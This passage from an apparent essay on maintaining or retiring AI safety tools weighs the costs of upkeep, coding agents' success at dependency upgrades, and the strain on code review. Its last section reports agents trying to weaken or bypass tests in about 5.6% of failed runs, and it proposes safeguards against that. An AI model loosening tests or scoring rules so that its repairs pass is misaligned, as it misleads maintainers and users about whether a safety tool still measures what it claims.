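Many tools should be retired. A fairness toolkit for models that few people still build takes up maintainers' time that could go to other work, and a duplicate tool splits users and bug reports. CHAOSS says that not every project can or should exist forever. A good idea can also last longer than its software, as Lucid's method did.

In the npm research, an abandoned package had on average only 19 direct dependents that were still under development. Maintaining a tool for three years at the lowest rate above costs $180,000, or about $9,500 for each of 19 projects. If each project could switch to an alternative for less than that, helping them move would be cheaper than maintaining the tool. Miller and colleagues call for more emphasis on responsible use and less on indefinite maintenance. *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, an earlier interview study by Miller,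 Kästner and Vasilescu, also argues for supporting users through abandonment.

However, the figure of 19 excludes closed-source users, who may be the most important ones for safety tools, and projects that depend on a package indirectly. The answer would also be very different for TransformerLens, which more than 500 public repositories rely on.

The tools that survive are not necessarily the most useful, which is another problem with calling the process healthy selection. AI Fairness 360 stalled despite having about as many downloads as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which had military funding. Independent researchers and journalists may badly need a tool but be unable to pay for it. Funders support the tools they want, and these only partly overlap with the tools that would make AI systems safer.

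The usual argument against letting tools fall out of use is that past safety results must stay reproducible. Suppose a company releases a model after a test finds little deception, and the model deceives a customer two years later. Investigators would need to run the test again to find out whether it was faulty or the model behaved differently in real use.

This reply supports preserving a tool more than developing it. A container, the records and the transcripts may be enough to repeat an old result, for a small fraction of a maintainer's salary. Continued development is necessary when people want to run the same test on new models. Using an old library of attacks for this could even be harmful, since Owotogbe and colleagues warn that outdated tests can give a false sense of security. The decision therefore depends mainly on whether anyone still needs new results. If nobody does, a funder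 can reasonably stop paying for development and spend a little on a good archive.

### Can AI agents do the upkeep?

Coding agents can already do a good part of the repair work. The best model in *Byam* (2025) fixed 27 of 103 (26%) software builds that a dependency update had broken. A year later, the best agent that Luo and colleagues tested completed 100 of 203 (49%) upgrades. The two tests used different tasks, so the rise doesn't measure progress precisely.

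Luo and colleagues started with 4,660 real pull requests in which a bot had proposed a new version of a dependency and a person then had to change the project's own code. They kept a task only if it passed four checks:

- The original project worked.
- The upgrade alone failed the updated tests.
- The upgrade together with the human repair passed them.
- The repair without the upgrade failed.

These checks make it very likely that the upgrade caused the failure and that the repair fixed it. Each agent had an hour per task and could not see the final tests or the human solution.

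GPT-5.5 running in GitHub's Copilot CLI had the best result, with a margin of error from about 42% to 56%. The same model solved only 70 of the 203 tasks in another agent program, so the software around a model matters a lot. When given short instructions to read the migration guide, search the whole repository and test the result, the best agent completed 115 tasks (57%). There were 65 tasks that no agent solved.

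These figures could be too high or too low for safety tools. Newer models are already available, including GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers used to help sort the failures, and the test left out the easy upgrades that bots handle alone. But it also left out upgrades that people had given up on, which may be common in a neglected tool. Only ten tasks were in Python, the language of most tools discussed here, and the best agents solved six of them.

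The failures are a reason for caution. In 36.5% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent changed only some of the affected code. In 31.5%, the new code ran but behaved wrongly. For instance, when one database component began to report an error for calculations that exceeded the largest allowed number, two agents wrote extra code to preserve the old behaviour and failed the hidden test. A similar mistake in an evaluation tool could make it produce plausible scores that no longer mean what users think.

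#### The cost of checking

An agent saves time only if checking its work is quicker than doing the work. The hours saved per upgrade are:

saving = p × m − r

Here p is the share of upgrades the agent completes, m is the hours a person needs to do one by hand, and r is the hours needed to check the agent's attempt. If p is 0.5, m is 8 and r is 2, the agent saves two hours per upgrade, but if checking takes four hours, the agent saves nothing. The formula also assumes that the reviewer can always tell a good repair from a bad one.

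Code review is already under strain in companies that use AI heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many accepted pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap.

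The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This evidence is weaker for safety tools, because developers reverse a change after they notice a fault, and a small error in a bias measure or a deception score can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues found that developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Ageing tools may therefore benefit least, though the company's older code also used older technology.

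*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public AI repositories from 224 organisations and found signs of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive contributors probably caused most of it.

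AI-written code can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. A company can pay for the extra time, but a volunteer who maintains a fairness toolkit at weekends may stop reviewing it.

Coding agents could also make abandonment harder to see. Nesbitt calls a project whose only recent activity comes from bots a "benevolent zombie", and notes that scheduled coding agents can now keep one going indefinitely without a person reading anything. Users of such a tool would learn more from the date of the last change a named person reviewed than from the date of the latest activity.

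#### When a model repairs its own test

An agent that repairs a safety tool may run on a model that the tool tests, a problem most software doesn't have. For example, a Claude model could repair Petri, which could then test the next Claude. The repair could go wrong even if the agent has no wish to protect itself. If it is told to make the failing tests pass, the easiest way may be to loosen a test or change how a scorer treats missing answers.

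Luo and colleagues found clear attempts to weaken or bypass the tests in 71 of 1,262 unsuccessful runs (5.6%). This figure is approximate because AI models labeled the runs and often disagreed at first. Tampering didn't help the agents in this study because the final tests were hidden. In an ordinary repository, the agent can usually edit both the code and its tests, and a hurried maintainer might see only that every test had passed.

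Several precautions would reduce the risk:

- The maintainers keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them.
- A person approves every change to scoring rules, judge instructions and tests.
- An agent from a different company does the repair, or at least reviews it.
- The repaired tool grades a stored set of transcripts again, and someone investigates any score that has changed.

Grading the transcripts again is the most direct check, since it measures what users care about. It works best with a fixed scoring program, because an AI judge can score the same transcript slightly differently each time. Maintainers who use an AI judge first need to know how much its scores normally vary. Using another company's model as the judge helps less if both models make the same mistakes, or if that company would benefit from making a competitor look bad.

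With these precautions, agents are best suited to tasks that have an exact right answer. For example, a fairness toolkit should compute the same ratio after an upgrade, and a TransformerLens adapter should reproduce the original model's output. Rewriting a judge's definition of deception has no exact right answer, so a person who understands the test still has to decide whether the new wording measures the same thing.
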